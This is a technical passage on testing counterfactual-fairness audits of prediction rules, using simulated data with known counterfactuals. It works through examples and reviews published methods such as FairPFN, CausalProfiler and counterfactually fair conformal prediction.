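The method was tested on 1,000 synthetic cases with a binary protected attribute, S, and two continuous features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives results for one of three classifiers, a gradient boosting model that uses only X₁ and X₂. The positive switch rate here is the share of people rejected with S=0 who would have been approved with S=1.

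| Constraint | Graphs found | Average positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| S comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| A stricter causal order | 100 | 0.588 | 0.500 to 0.704 |
| No arrow from S to X₂ | 100 | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |
| No arrow from S to X₁ | 209 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

Knowing that S comes first narrows the interval from 68 points to 21, and a stricter order narrows it only a little more. The last row has the narrowest interval, but its constraint is false.

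We can check this from the number of graphs. If three variables form a chain, three graphs fit the data equally well, and if all three are linked to one another, six do. Suppose 91 samples gave the chain S – X₁ – X₂ and nine linked all three variables. The total would be 91 × 3 + 9 × 6 = 327, which matches the first row. Forbidding an arrow from S to X₁ leaves two of the three graphs and three of the six, for a total of 91 × 2 + 9 × 3 = 209, which matches the last row. So S and X₁ have a direct link. The arrow must run from S to X₁, because S is a coin flip in this simulation and X₁ cannot cause it.

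Because the method could reverse the arrow and make X₁ a cause of S, it did not reject the false constraint. Changing S then leaves X₁ as it is, and almost no decisions switch. Valério and colleagues also calculate the uncertainty of the arrows among S and its effects, on a scale from 0 to 1, but this does not reveal the mistake either. It was 0.61 without constraints, 0.37 with the correct constraint that S comes first, and only 0.26 with the false one. An auditor could catch this particular mistake by looking at the graphs, since a test score cannot cause a person's sex.

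The average of 0.21 in the first row can also mislead, because most of the graphs give rates well above or below it. The rate is around 0.6 in the 118 of the 327 graphs where an arrow runs from S to X₁, and near zero in most of the others.

Valério and colleagues also trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from the COMPAS dataset, without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before all the other features, and their method assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Changing a defendant's race from White to African-American turned 27 to 42 percent of low-risk predictions into high-risk ones, depending on the classifier. For gradient boosting, the rate and both ends of its 95 percent interval were 28.8 percent.

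Rho and colleagues, by contrast, reported that race had no effect on the COMPAS score. The two studies examine different predictions and compare slightly different groups, but their assumptions alone could explain the contrast. An association between race and prior offences must be an effect of race if race comes first and nothing hidden influences both, but race has no effect on prior offences if hidden common causes account for the whole association. Each study's intervals exclude the possibility assumed in the other.

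### Building predictors with a partly known graph

Someone who wants to build a fair predictor may not need the full graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort features by whether S affects them in all, some or none of the graphs that fit the data. By Kusner and colleagues' Lemma 1, a predictor that uses only features from the last group is counterfactually fair, whichever of these graphs is true. Zuo and colleagues also prove that if nothing in the graph causes S, then S affects each feature in either all of these graphs or none of them.

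They compared several predictors on 100 random linear models with ten variables each. Unfairness is the average absolute change in the prediction when S changes:

| Features used | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All, including S | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except S | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Those that S affects in some or none of the graphs | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Those that S does not affect in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
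| Those that S affects in none of the graphs | 0 | 1.137 |

Not knowing the true graph raised the fair predictor's error by only about 7 percent. Most of the accuracy loss came from excluding the features that S affects. The zero unfairness in the last row was guaranteed because Zuo and colleagues derived the list of possible graphs from the true one instead of learning it from data. They also assume no hidden confounders.

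For real records of 395 school students, the graph had to be learned from the data. In the learned graph, sex affected only how much alcohol students drank on weekdays and at weekends, how often they went out and how long they studied. Leaving out sex and these four features raised the error in predicting mathematics grades only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.51. But with so few records, a discovery algorithm can miss a weak effect of sex on another feature. The supposedly fair predictions would then use that feature and still be affected by sex.

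## Building a test in which the true counterfactuals are known

Nobody can check whether sex still affects the predicted grades of those 395 students, because each has only one sex and one school record. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that no real dataset exists for evaluating methods that answer counterfactual questions.

A simulation can supply both versions of a person. A simulated person is a set of values that a program draws for the background variables, so the program can run the equations on those values once with S=0 and again with S=1. The tester gives one version to the audit method and keeps the other to check the method's answer.

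### The procedure

For a binary S and a single feature X, the whole test fits in a few lines:

```
choose an equation g for X, a distribution for U, and a rule f
repeat for many datasets:
    for each person i:
        draw S[i] and U[i]
        X[i]      = g(S[i], U[i])
        X_alt[i]  = g(1 - S[i], U[i])          # the same U[i]
        change[i] = f(X_alt[i], 1 - S[i]) - f(X[i], S[i])
    truth = average of |change|
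    hide U, X_alt and change
    estimate = audit(S, X, f)
    record estimate - truth
```

Here f is the prediction rule and `audit` is the method under test. Like an outside auditor, `audit` has access to everyone's S and X and to the rule's output for any file. With several features, g stands for all their equations, which the program runs in causal order. Confounders keep their values in the second version because S does not affect them.

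The first line leaves the tester a lot of freedom, and a few hand-picked equations can make a method look better than it is by matching its assumptions. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) therefore automates the choice. The tester specifies a family of causal models, for example by the number of variables, the density of arrows and the type of equation, and the program draws models from it at random. With flexible enough equations for discrete variables, it can produce any model in the family, though some may appear very rarely.

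Panayiotou and colleagues also record the true graph and the assumptions that each simulated world satisfies, because the meaning of an audit method's error depends on them. If the method's assumptions hold and are strong enough to identify the answer, the error measures how well the method works with limited data. If the assumptions fail, the error measures how much a false assumption distorts the result. A test that covers only the first case gives little idea of how the method would perform on real data.

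### Using the same U twice

Mistakenly drawing a new U for the second version of each person can ruin the test. In the running model, the rule X − 2S equals U, so it is perfectly fair. But if an applicant with U = 0.5 gets −1.2 in the second draw, the program records a change of 1.7 points that has nothing to do with S. Across the population, the rule would appear to have a mean absolute change of 1.13 instead of 0.

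The second versions would still have the right distribution as a group, because they are a random sample of the population under the other value of S. The faulty program can therefore test estimates of the interventional contrast, but not estimates of individual changes. For the employer who approves a person when exactly one of S and U equals 1, it would correctly give both approval rates as 50 percent, but it would show half of the decisions switching when all of them do.

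The mistake can reverse the ranking of two audit methods. In the running model, the three-step calculation gives everyone's counterfactual score exactly, but its root-mean-square error against redrawn scores is 1.41. A method that skips abduction, ignoring the file and assigning everyone the average score of the other group, has an error of 1, so the test would rank it as more accurate.

The simulations in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoid this problem by changing only the protected attribute in the equation for X and holding the background variables fixed. Benchmarks from research on treatment effects need more care. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) uses several, including one with 4,802 records and 82 covariates. These benchmarks supply one outcome per record and the expected outcome under each treatment, but the paper notes that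 comparing one individual's two outcomes also requires the same noise under both treatments.

Such benchmarks simulate only the outcome and keep a person's features the same under either treatment. In fairness research, the attribute S can change the features too, so these benchmarks can test an attribute swap but not a full counterfactual.

### Scoring the audit

Four scores cover most of what a tester needs to know:

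- The error per person is the difference between the estimated and the true counterfactual prediction. The root mean square of these errors summarises them for a dataset.
- The bias of the unfairness estimate is the average of estimate minus truth over many simulated datasets.
- A false pass is an unfair rule that the audit accepts, and a false alarm is a fair rule that it rejects. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a change counts as unfair, and has to include both fair and unfair rules.
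- Interval coverage is the share of datasets in which the audit's interval contains the true value. For 95 percent intervals, it should be about 95 percent.

Measuring coverage takes many datasets, so the single simulated model in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* could not establish it. Even with 100 datasets, the measured coverage of a method whose true coverage is 95 percent will often fall anywhere from 91 to 99 percent. The tester should also report the width of the intervals, since an interval that includes every possible value always contains the true one.

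To measure the error per person when the file does not determine U, the tester should compare the estimate with the true distribution given the file, not with the one value that the simulation happened to produce. In the simplified Berkeley model, for example, each woman who applied to arts would have had either a 10 percent or an 80 percent chance of admission as a man, depending on her inclination towards science, U_D. The tester knows which because the simulation contains U_D. An auditor who has only her file can do no better than the average, 38 percent, which is wrong by 28 or 42 points for every one of these women.

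### A test in numbers

Suppose the tester chooses the equation

X = 2S + (1 + S)U,

where U is standard normal and S is a fair coin. Group 0 scores U, and group 1 scores 2 + 2U. Belonging to group 1 now doubles the effect of U as well as adding two points. The auditor sees only S and X and assumes additive errors, as in the original running model: X = a + bS + E, where each person keeps the same E if S changes.

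With enough data, the auditor finds a = 0 and b = 2, which reproduces both group means exactly. The individual counterfactuals are wrong, however. The applicant with S=1 and a score of 2.5 has U = 0.25 in this world and would have scored 0.25 in group 0, but the auditor calculates 0.5. In general:

- For a member of group 0, the true counterfactual score is 2 + 2U and the auditor's is 2 + U, an error of −U.
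- For a member of group 1, the true counterfactual score is U and the auditor's is 2U, an error of U.

The errors average zero, and their root mean square is 1, as large as the standard deviation of scores in group 0.

How much this matters depends on the prediction rule under audit. The table shows the mean absolute change in the prediction when S changes:

| Prediction rule | True change | Auditor's estimate | Result |
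|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.02 | 2.00 | Correctly rejected |
| X − 2S | 0.80 | 0 | False pass |
| (X − 2S)/(1 + S) | 0 | 0.60 | False alarm |

The auditor's estimate for the raw score is almost perfect, although the counterfactuals behind it are as inaccurate as before. A test that used only this rule and reported only the bias would have missed that inaccuracy.

The rule X − 2S was fair in the running model. Here its prediction for a person is U in group 0 and 2U in group 1, so changing S changes the prediction by U, which averages 0.80 points in absolute value. The auditor adds two points to the score when changing S from 0 to 1, but the rule subtracts two points for S, so the auditor finds no change. If the employer approves predictions above 1, the true switch rate is 15 percent, and the auditor again estimates zero.

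The last rule recovers U exactly and is perfectly fair, but it fails the audit because the auditor's counterfactual files have the wrong spread. The same false assumption also led the audit to pass an unfair rule.

With 500 people in each group, the auditor's estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.1, so the estimated change for X − 2S would rarely exceed 0.2. A 95 percent interval that allowed only for this sampling error would almost never contain the true change of 0.80, and a larger sample would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

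In this case, the auditor could have discovered the mistake. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, but the additive equation implies equal spreads. The auditor could usually detect the difference with a few dozen records from each group, and then fit an equation that allows for it.

The new equation would still assume that everyone keeps their rank. An error in that assumption, like a wrong value of ρ in the earlier model, would be undetectable from the records.

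The simulation in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* would mislead an auditor who assumes that group membership shifts the main feature by a constant. Ability, V, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the feature equals V in group 1 and −V in group 0. The feature therefore runs evenly from 0 to 1 in group 1 and from −1 to 0 in group 0, so a shift of one point fits both groups perfectly. A member of group 1 with V = 0.9 would have had a feature of −0.9 in group 0, but the auditor would calculate −0.1. No check on the distribution of the feature would reveal the error.

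### What "known" means

Researchers use the phrase "ground truth" for counterfactuals that come from very different sources. In a fully specified simulation, the tester writes the equations and draws U. The counterfactuals are exact because the equations and U fully define what would have happened to each simulated person. Sometimes they can be derived with algebra. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) uses artificial insurance data with five independent, normally distributed background variables, so the exact counterfactual distributions can be calculated. The tester still doesn't know whether any real population resembles the simulated one.

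To get closer to real data, many researchers fit a causal model to real records and then treat the model as true, as Kusner and colleagues did with the law school survey. For the same survey, *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* uses LiNGAM, which infers linear equations and the direction of the arrows by assuming that the error terms are not normally distributed. The paper also assumes that nothing in the graph causes race or gender and that first-year grades affect no other variable.

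These are the students' true counterfactuals only if the fitted equations are right. Suppose that real scores followed the unequal-spread equation above, but a tester kept the real files and computed the counterfactuals from a fitted additive model. The unfairness of X − 2S would then be 0 in the answer key. The tester would give a bad mark to an audit method that correctly reported 0.80 and a perfect mark to the additive auditor.

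Fitted models can also be unstable. RealCause, a widely used program, trains a generative model on existing data to create benchmarks with known effects. Poinsot and colleagues tried it on a dataset with a true average effect of 4.02, for which the program's developers had reported an error of 0.17. Over 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the dataset, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. These errors were in the average effect, which is normally easier to get right than individual counterfactuals. The ranking of the methods under test also changed, and the best method on one run could be among the worst on another.

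Other researchers obtain the counterfactuals from a neural network. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, propose EXOC, a method that adds latent variables to the causal model to make predictions fairer without losing much accuracy. To test it, they build their data in four steps:

1. Take real records: 20,412 law students or 31,979 people from the Adult census data, with race as the protected attribute.
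2. Train a variational autoencoder whose decoder reconstructs a person's features and outcome from latent numbers, H, and from S.
3. During training, penalise differences between racial groups in the distribution of H.
4. Keep a person's H, change S, and run the decoder again.

Tian and colleagues call the results "groundtruth counterfactuals". They are known in the sense that anyone with the trained decoder can reproduce them. They are true of artificial people whose features come from this decoder, but they are true of the real students only if H captures the background variables that would have stayed the same with a different race. The penalty in step 3 cannot guarantee this, as the earlier example of an autoencoder that reversed everyone's rank showed. A decoder is also harder to criticise than a fitted equation, because nobody can read off what it assumes about the effect of race.

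The penalty comes from CLAIRE, a method by Ma and colleagues that Tian and colleagues also compare with EXOC. Such a test could favour the method, because CLAIRE's training and the test's true counterfactuals depend on similar assumptions.

To compute the score, Tian and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions of predictions for every pair of racial groups, then average the distances. The decoder supplies both versions of each person, but the distances don't use this pairing, so opposite changes in individual predictions can cancel out.

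### When the file does not determine U

In the worked test, one score and one equation were enough to calculate U. Real files are rarely so informative, and then even a tester who knows every equation has to work out which values of U fit the file and how probable each one is. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, illustrate the problem with three variables:

- Z = U_Z
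- X = Z + U_X
- Y = X + Z + U_Y

The three background variables are independent and standard normal. Suppose we observe only that Y = 1 and want to know what Y would have been had X been −1. Substituting the equations into one another gives U_Y + U_X + 2U_Z = 1, which infinitely many combinations satisfy. Because all the variables are normal, we can still use algebra to find the distribution of the counterfactual Y, which has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.5. If we set X to −1 without using the observation, Y has a mean of −1 and a variance of 2.

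For most models, no such formula exists. An obvious alternative is to simulate many people and keep those who match the file, but with a continuous variable such as income practically nobody matches exactly. Karvanen and colleagues solve this with a particle filter, an algorithm that maintains a large set of candidate values, or particles, and repeatedly discards the improbable ones. Each particle here is one possible setting of the background variables. The algorithm takes the observed variables in causal order:

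1. If the variable is continuous, adjust its error term in each particle so that the equation gives exactly the observed value. Then weight the particle by how probable the observed value was, given the rest of the particle.
2. If the variable is discrete, keep only the particles that give the observed value.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the remaining ones, in proportion to any weights, and go on to the next variable.
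4. After the last variable, change S and run the equations on every particle.

In the example, a particle with U_Z = 0 and U_X = 0 must have U_Y = 1 to match the evidence. A particle with U_Z = 1 and U_X = 1 must have U_Y = −2, which is less probable, so the algorithm selects the first particle about 4.5 times as often as the second.

The method allows hidden confounders, which the causal normalizing flows of Javaloy and colleagues rule out. It requires each continuous variable in the evidence to increase steadily with its own error term.

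Its answers are approximate, and they get worse as the file gets longer, because each round of selection leaves fewer distinct particles. Karvanen and colleagues measured this on random linear models whose exact distribution they could calculate. The share of final particles that were distinct fell from 49 percent with five variables, one of them observed, to 4 percent with 50 variables, nine of them observed. In the larger models, the spread from 1,000 particles was on average only 38 percent of the correct one. A million particles brought this to 95 percent and took about two minutes. With too few particles, a tester's answer key would greatly understate the uncertainty about each person's counterfactual.

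Karvanen and colleagues applied the algorithm to an invented bank. Their causal model has 14 observed variables, including income, savings, education, address and loan default, and five hidden confounders. Gender and ethnicity are the protected attributes. They simulated training data and fitted three models to predict default. Model A could use every variable, model B left out gender and ethnicity, and model C used only the direct causes of default other than gender and ethnicity.

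For each of 1,000 simulated applicants, they computed the predicted risk under all six combinations of gender and ethnicity and took the difference between the highest and the lowest:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no difference | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Applicants with a difference below 0.01 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Median difference | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Largest difference | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |

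The median change in predicted risk was negligible under every model, but under model B one applicant's predicted risk varied by 25 percentage points. This variation can't be seen from the median alone, so an audit should also report the largest changes.

Model C gets a perfect result because this test uses a path-specific definition of fairness, which holds the direct causes of default, such as income and education, at their actual values. Model C uses only these causes as inputs, so its predictions cannot change. Under the original criterion, ethnicity could also change an applicant's education and income, and model C would very probably fail. The algorithm can test that criterion too, if it changes S without fixing the other variables. The path-specific definition also explains model B's result, because ethnicity can still affect only two of its inputs, the number of children and the address,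 and gender can affect none.

Karvanen and colleagues suggest that auditors could use such simulations even without real data or knowledge of the true causal model. The auditor would try several reasonable models and treat unfairness under any of them as a sign that the prediction rule is not fair in general. This standard is cautious, but it can reject a rule that is actually fair. In the worked test, assuming additive errors would have seemed reasonable to an auditor without data, but that assumption made the only fair rule look unfair.

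## What tests with known counterfactuals have found, and how far they carry over to real data

Four recent studies tested methods for fair prediction or decision-making on synthetic data with known counterfactuals. One method received only a table of records, two received a table and a causal graph, and one received the true counterfactuals.

### FairPFN and its artificial training data

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to remove the effects of a protected attribute without a causal graph. The user supplies a table of records and specifies which column is S. FairPFN then predicts a yes-or-no outcome for new people as if S had no effect. The training repeated four steps:

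1. Generate a random causal model in which S has two values and nothing causes it.
2. Run the model to produce a table of people with their S, features and outcomes.
3. Delete every arrow out of S and run the model again with the same background variables. This gives each person a "fair" outcome.
4. Show the transformer part of the original table, and train it to predict the fair outcomes of the remaining people from their original files.

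Robertson and colleagues used about 1.5 million random models, and training took about three days on one graphics card.

Training the transformer on fair outcomes doesn't guarantee counterfactually fair predictions, even with unlimited data. The fair outcomes depend only on background variables, so a predictor that computed them exactly would be counterfactually fair. But the transformer has to estimate them from a person's file, and even a good estimate can depend on S. Suppose a test score is U + N in group 0 and 2U + N in group 1, where U is ability, N is luck, and both are standard normal. The best estimate of U is 0.5 times the score in group 0 and 0.4 times the score in group 1. Someone with U = 1 and N = 0 would get an estimate of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1.

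To test FairPFN, Robertson and colleagues wrote six kinds of causal model by hand and generated 100 datasets from each kind, each with 100 to 10,000 people. Some of the competing methods used the true background variables or counterfactuals. Even so, on 40 percent of the 600 datasets, no competitor improved on FairPFN in fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other.

Fairness in this comparison means the interventional contrast in the predicted probability. FairPFN's contrast mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero, and the largest errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 people. FairPFN tended to overcorrect when S had very strong effects.

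A second comparison uses one of the competing methods as a fair benchmark for individual predictions. This method averages a model's predictions for a person's actual file and true counterfactual file, so the result is the same whichever of the two is the actual one. The differences between FairPFN's predictions and the benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary model. An attribute swap, which is much simpler and needs no causal knowledge, achieved most of this improvement, with a standard deviation of 0.07. It runs the ordinary model twice, with S recorded as 0 and as 1, and averages the results. FairPFN was closer to the benchmark than the swap in the test of indirect effects (0.05 against 0.08) but further away in the test of direct effects (0.03 against 0.00).

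All six kinds of model match the assumptions behind the training data. Robertson and colleagues also tested the same transformer, unchanged, on mechanisms that broke those assumptions. When another variable caused S, or when there were several protected attributes, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. It outputs a predicted probability whether or not the assumptions hold, so a user with real data would get no warning when they fail.

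The tests on real records used counterfactuals from causal models fitted to the same data. On the law school survey, changing race moved FairPFN's predictions by less than 0.05. For the Adult census data, the paper's main text gives a maximum change of less than 0.2, but an appendix caption gives a maximum of 0.75 and a mean of 0.01. The census data were also an easy case on average, since the workshop version, *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2024), reports that race had an effect of only 0.03 on an ordinary model's predictions.

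### Neural causal models on the Insurance data

A neural causal model is a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, the analyst supplies the causal graph and the networks learn the equations. One network produces a person's features from S and random noise, and a second infers the noise from that person's record. The main test uses 5,000 records of artificial insurance data with a continuous protected attribute, four features and an outcome.

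Training pushes the first network to reproduce the observed features for each value of S. It also requires the counterfactual files, taken together, to have the distribution that the features would have under do(S=s). Correct counterfactuals must meet this second condition, but it does not determine any individual's counterfactual. In the earlier model with two possible scores per person, every value of the correlation ρ satisfies it.

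According to the paper, many models can pass all these checks, so it adds an optional penalty that keeps each counterfactual file close to the actual one. In the running model, too strong a penalty would shrink the two-point effect of S on the score, so an audit would understate the unfairness of a rule based on that score.

The Insurance data could show whether this happens, because the exact counterfactual distributions can be calculated, but the reported experiment does not test it. The experiment uses the same generator throughout and compares two ways of penalising an unfair predictor. The older penalty compares average predictions, and the new one compares whole distributions for each file.

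A plot shows a better balance between accuracy and fairness with the new penalty, but the paper gives no numbers for the difference. The comparison also favours the new penalty, because the penalty directly reduces the fairness score during training. It is still unknown whether the generated counterfactuals were correct.

### Conformal prediction with true and noisy counterfactuals

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a range that contains the true outcome for a chosen share of people, such as 90 percent. The simplest version measures a model's errors on held-out records and finds the size that 90 percent of those errors do not exceed. The range then extends that far above and below each new prediction.

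For the rule Ŷ = 0.5X − 0.5 in the running model, that size is 1.14. The applicant with S=1 and a score of 2.5 has a prediction of 0.75 and a range from −0.39 to 1.89. With S=0, the range would have been −1.39 to 0.89. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* measures the disparity between two such ranges as 1 minus the length of their overlap divided by the length they cover together, so 0 means identical ranges and 1 means no overlap. The disparity here is 1 − 1.28/3.28 = 0.61.

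The paper's method changes the error measure to the average of a possible outcome's distances from the actual and counterfactual predictions. Swapping the two predictions doesn't change this average, so the range is the same for both values of S, from −0.57 to 1.07 in the example. The prediction itself remains unfair, since changing S would still lower it from 0.75 to −0.25.

One of the two synthetic tests uses these equations, where U₁ and U₂ are standard normal:

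- X = sin(U₁) + cos(S × U₂) + S + 0.1
- Y = 0.2X² + 1.2X + 0.2 + noise

Ordinary ranges had an average disparity of 0.71. With the true counterfactuals, the new method reduced this to 0 and still covered 90 percent of outcomes, but the average length of the ranges grew from 2.03 to 2.97. The best of the retrained fair predictors gave ranges of about the same length but had a squared error of 0.83, compared with 0.38 for the original predictor.

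Once the method has the true counterfactuals, the zero disparity follows from the algebra. An analyst with only the observed data could not have achieved it here. The score is sin(U₁) + 1.1 for S=0, and that same score plus cos(U₂) for S=1. The effect of S on a member of group 0 is therefore cos(U₂), which has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Nothing in that person's observed data depends on U₂, so even an analyst who knew both equations could not calculate the counterfactual score. The paper's fairness proof assumes that the observed data determine the background variables. This simulation violates that assumption, but the violation cannot affect the results because the method receives the true counterfactuals.

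The researchers then added random noise before computing the counterfactuals. For three datasets, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 and went into the background variables. The fourth dataset consists of 393,423 short biographies, from which a model predicts a person's profession. There the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and went into the numerical representation of the text. The table shows the average disparity:

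| Dataset | Ordinary ranges or sets | New method, without noise | New method, with noise | Share of disparity that returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, numerical outcome | 0.713 | 0 | 0.118 | 17% |
| Synthetic, ten categories | 0.642 | 0 | 0.259 | 40% |
| Law school | 0.405 | 0 | 0.029 | 7% |
| Biographies | 0.199 | 0 | 0.109 | 55% |

The paper calls the increase slight, which is reasonable for the law school data, but for the biographies more than half of the original disparity returned. As the researchers added more noise, disparity rose for every method but stayed below that of the ordinary ranges. The counterfactuals in the last two rows came from a model or a manipulation of the text, and "without noise" means only that the researchers added no noise to them. The zeros therefore do not show that the researchers recovered the true counterfactuals.

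Random noise is also a relatively harmless kind of error because it has no consistent direction, unlike a wrong assumption about the effect of S. In the earlier case, family income accounts for half of the gap between the groups, so S changes a score by one point but the analyst assumes two. For the applicant with S=1 and a score of 2.5, the analyst uses a counterfactual score of 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the new method centres the range on 0.25. With S=0, the same applicant would have scored 1.5, and the analyst would have used a counterfactual score of 3.5 and centred the range on 0.75.

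The original rule predicts half a point less for this applicant with S=0, and the corrected range is half a point higher. The correction reverses the unfairness without reducing it. A test with random noise cannot reveal this kind of failure.

### Repeated decisions about the same person

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, study systems that make a series of decisions about each person. In their example, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids, an algorithm chose each week between a short automated call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. If ethnicity affects how patients report pain, it can affect each week's decision, which can in turn affect the next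 week's pain.

Wang and colleagues ask whether this week's decision would be the same if S had been different but all earlier decisions had stayed as they were. They hold earlier decisions fixed because nobody can undo them. Holding them fixed makes the criterion path-specific, since it does not correct for unfair treatment in earlier weeks.

To estimate a patient's counterfactual condition in a given week, their method:

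1. predicts the patient's condition from last week's condition, last week's decision and S
2. takes the difference between the actual condition and this prediction
3. makes the same prediction with the other value of S and last week's counterfactual condition
4. adds the difference from step 2

The decision rule receives the patient's estimated condition under every value of S. If the estimates are right, the rule gets the same input whichever value the patient actually has. The unfairness score is the rate at which decisions switch between the factual and counterfactual worlds, across all patients and weeks. A random policy scored 0, so the score is computed with its random choices held the same in both worlds.

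In the synthetic tests, the method was given the causal graph but had to learn the equations, one set linear and the other nonlinear. Both sets had additive noise, as the method assumes. Unfairness fell as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 people. A policy with access to the true counterfactual conditions had zero unfairness. A policy that ignored S became less fair as the effect of S increased. The policy that used S earned the most reward.

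These equations also limit how errors build up over time. In the standard linear version, an error in one week's counterfactual condition shrinks to between 20 and 80 percent of its size the following week. A chronic illness that changes little from week to week would be a harder test.

With data from 207 real patients, the unfairness scores were:

| Protected attribute | Policy that uses S | Policy that ignores S | New method |
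|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Sex | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Ethnicity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Compared with the first policy, the method greatly improves fair access to counselling, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but leaving S out achieves most of the gain. The remaining difference of 0.01 to 0.05 is similar to the variation they report across ten runs. The counterfactual decisions also depend on a neural network fitted to the patients' records, so the scores are only as reliable as that network.

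### The case for testing under correct assumptions

Many of these results come from data that suit the method under test. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this objection to their law school experiment and rejected it. They argue that theory already justifies an algorithm for the whole population if its assumptions hold, so experiments should keep those assumptions correct and mainly test how the algorithm performs with a limited sample. They treat checking the causal model as a separate task with its own literature.

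Simulations that satisfy a method's assumptions are useful for measuring sampling error, because false assumptions would make it harder to tell what caused the errors. In tests, FairPFN became unreliable below about 250 records, and Wang and colleagues showed how quickly unfairness falls with more training data.

Part of any causal model is untestable, as Kusner and colleagues accept, so analysts cannot fully verify the model they use. Collecting more records reduces sampling error but does not reduce an error in the untestable part.

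When a fitted model supplies the counterfactuals, experiments on real records do not show whether findings from tests with known counterfactuals carry over to real data, because the method being tested and the fitted model can share the same mistake.

Results were worse than in the main tests when the causal assumptions were false. FairPFN stopped working when another variable caused the sensitive attribute S. In the earlier experiment by Ma, Zhang and Guo, reversing one arrow in the graph made predictions less fair. Both experiments isolate the effect of a false assumption because the researchers kept the estimation method fixed and changed either the mechanism or the assumptions about it.

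### A more demanding test

The model with two possible scores per person provides a small example of a better test. Its correlation ρ changes the counterfactuals without changing the distribution of the records. The table shows the true mean absolute change in four prediction rules:

| Prediction rule | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that S does not affect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
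| X − 2S | 0 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| X − 2S, ignoring the sign | 0 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0 |
| X | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.10 | 2.33 |

With enough data, an audit that assumes preserved ranks produces the figures in the first column, whichever mechanism generated the records. It would appear perfectly accurate in a simulation that used only ρ = 1. The full table shows that the audit's conclusion is reliable for the raw score X but not for X − 2S.

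The same distinction applies to real data. If nothing confounds S, an auditor with these records can conclude that the raw score changes by between 2.00 and 2.33 points on average, however people's two scores are related. For X − 2S, the average change could be anywhere from 0 to 1.60. A test suite should reward a method that reports this wide range and penalise one that confidently reports 0. *CausalProfiler* can draw many causal models at random, but it is unlikely to draw several that produce the same records, so testers need to construct those deliberately.

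The suite should also include datasets that violate assumptions in ways detectable from the data, as the unequal spreads did in the earlier worked test. The tester can then record whether the method detects the violation as well as how wrong its estimate is. Other datasets should contain a hidden cause of S or leave out people who never applied, since it may be impossible to detect either problem from the records.

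A test suite should include rules with no true unfairness, a small amount, and a large amount. Without fair rules in the suite, a method that rejects everything would look excellent. Some unfair rules should have effects that cancel out in the average. Testers should run every case with both small and large samples to separate sampling error from errors in the method or its assumptions.
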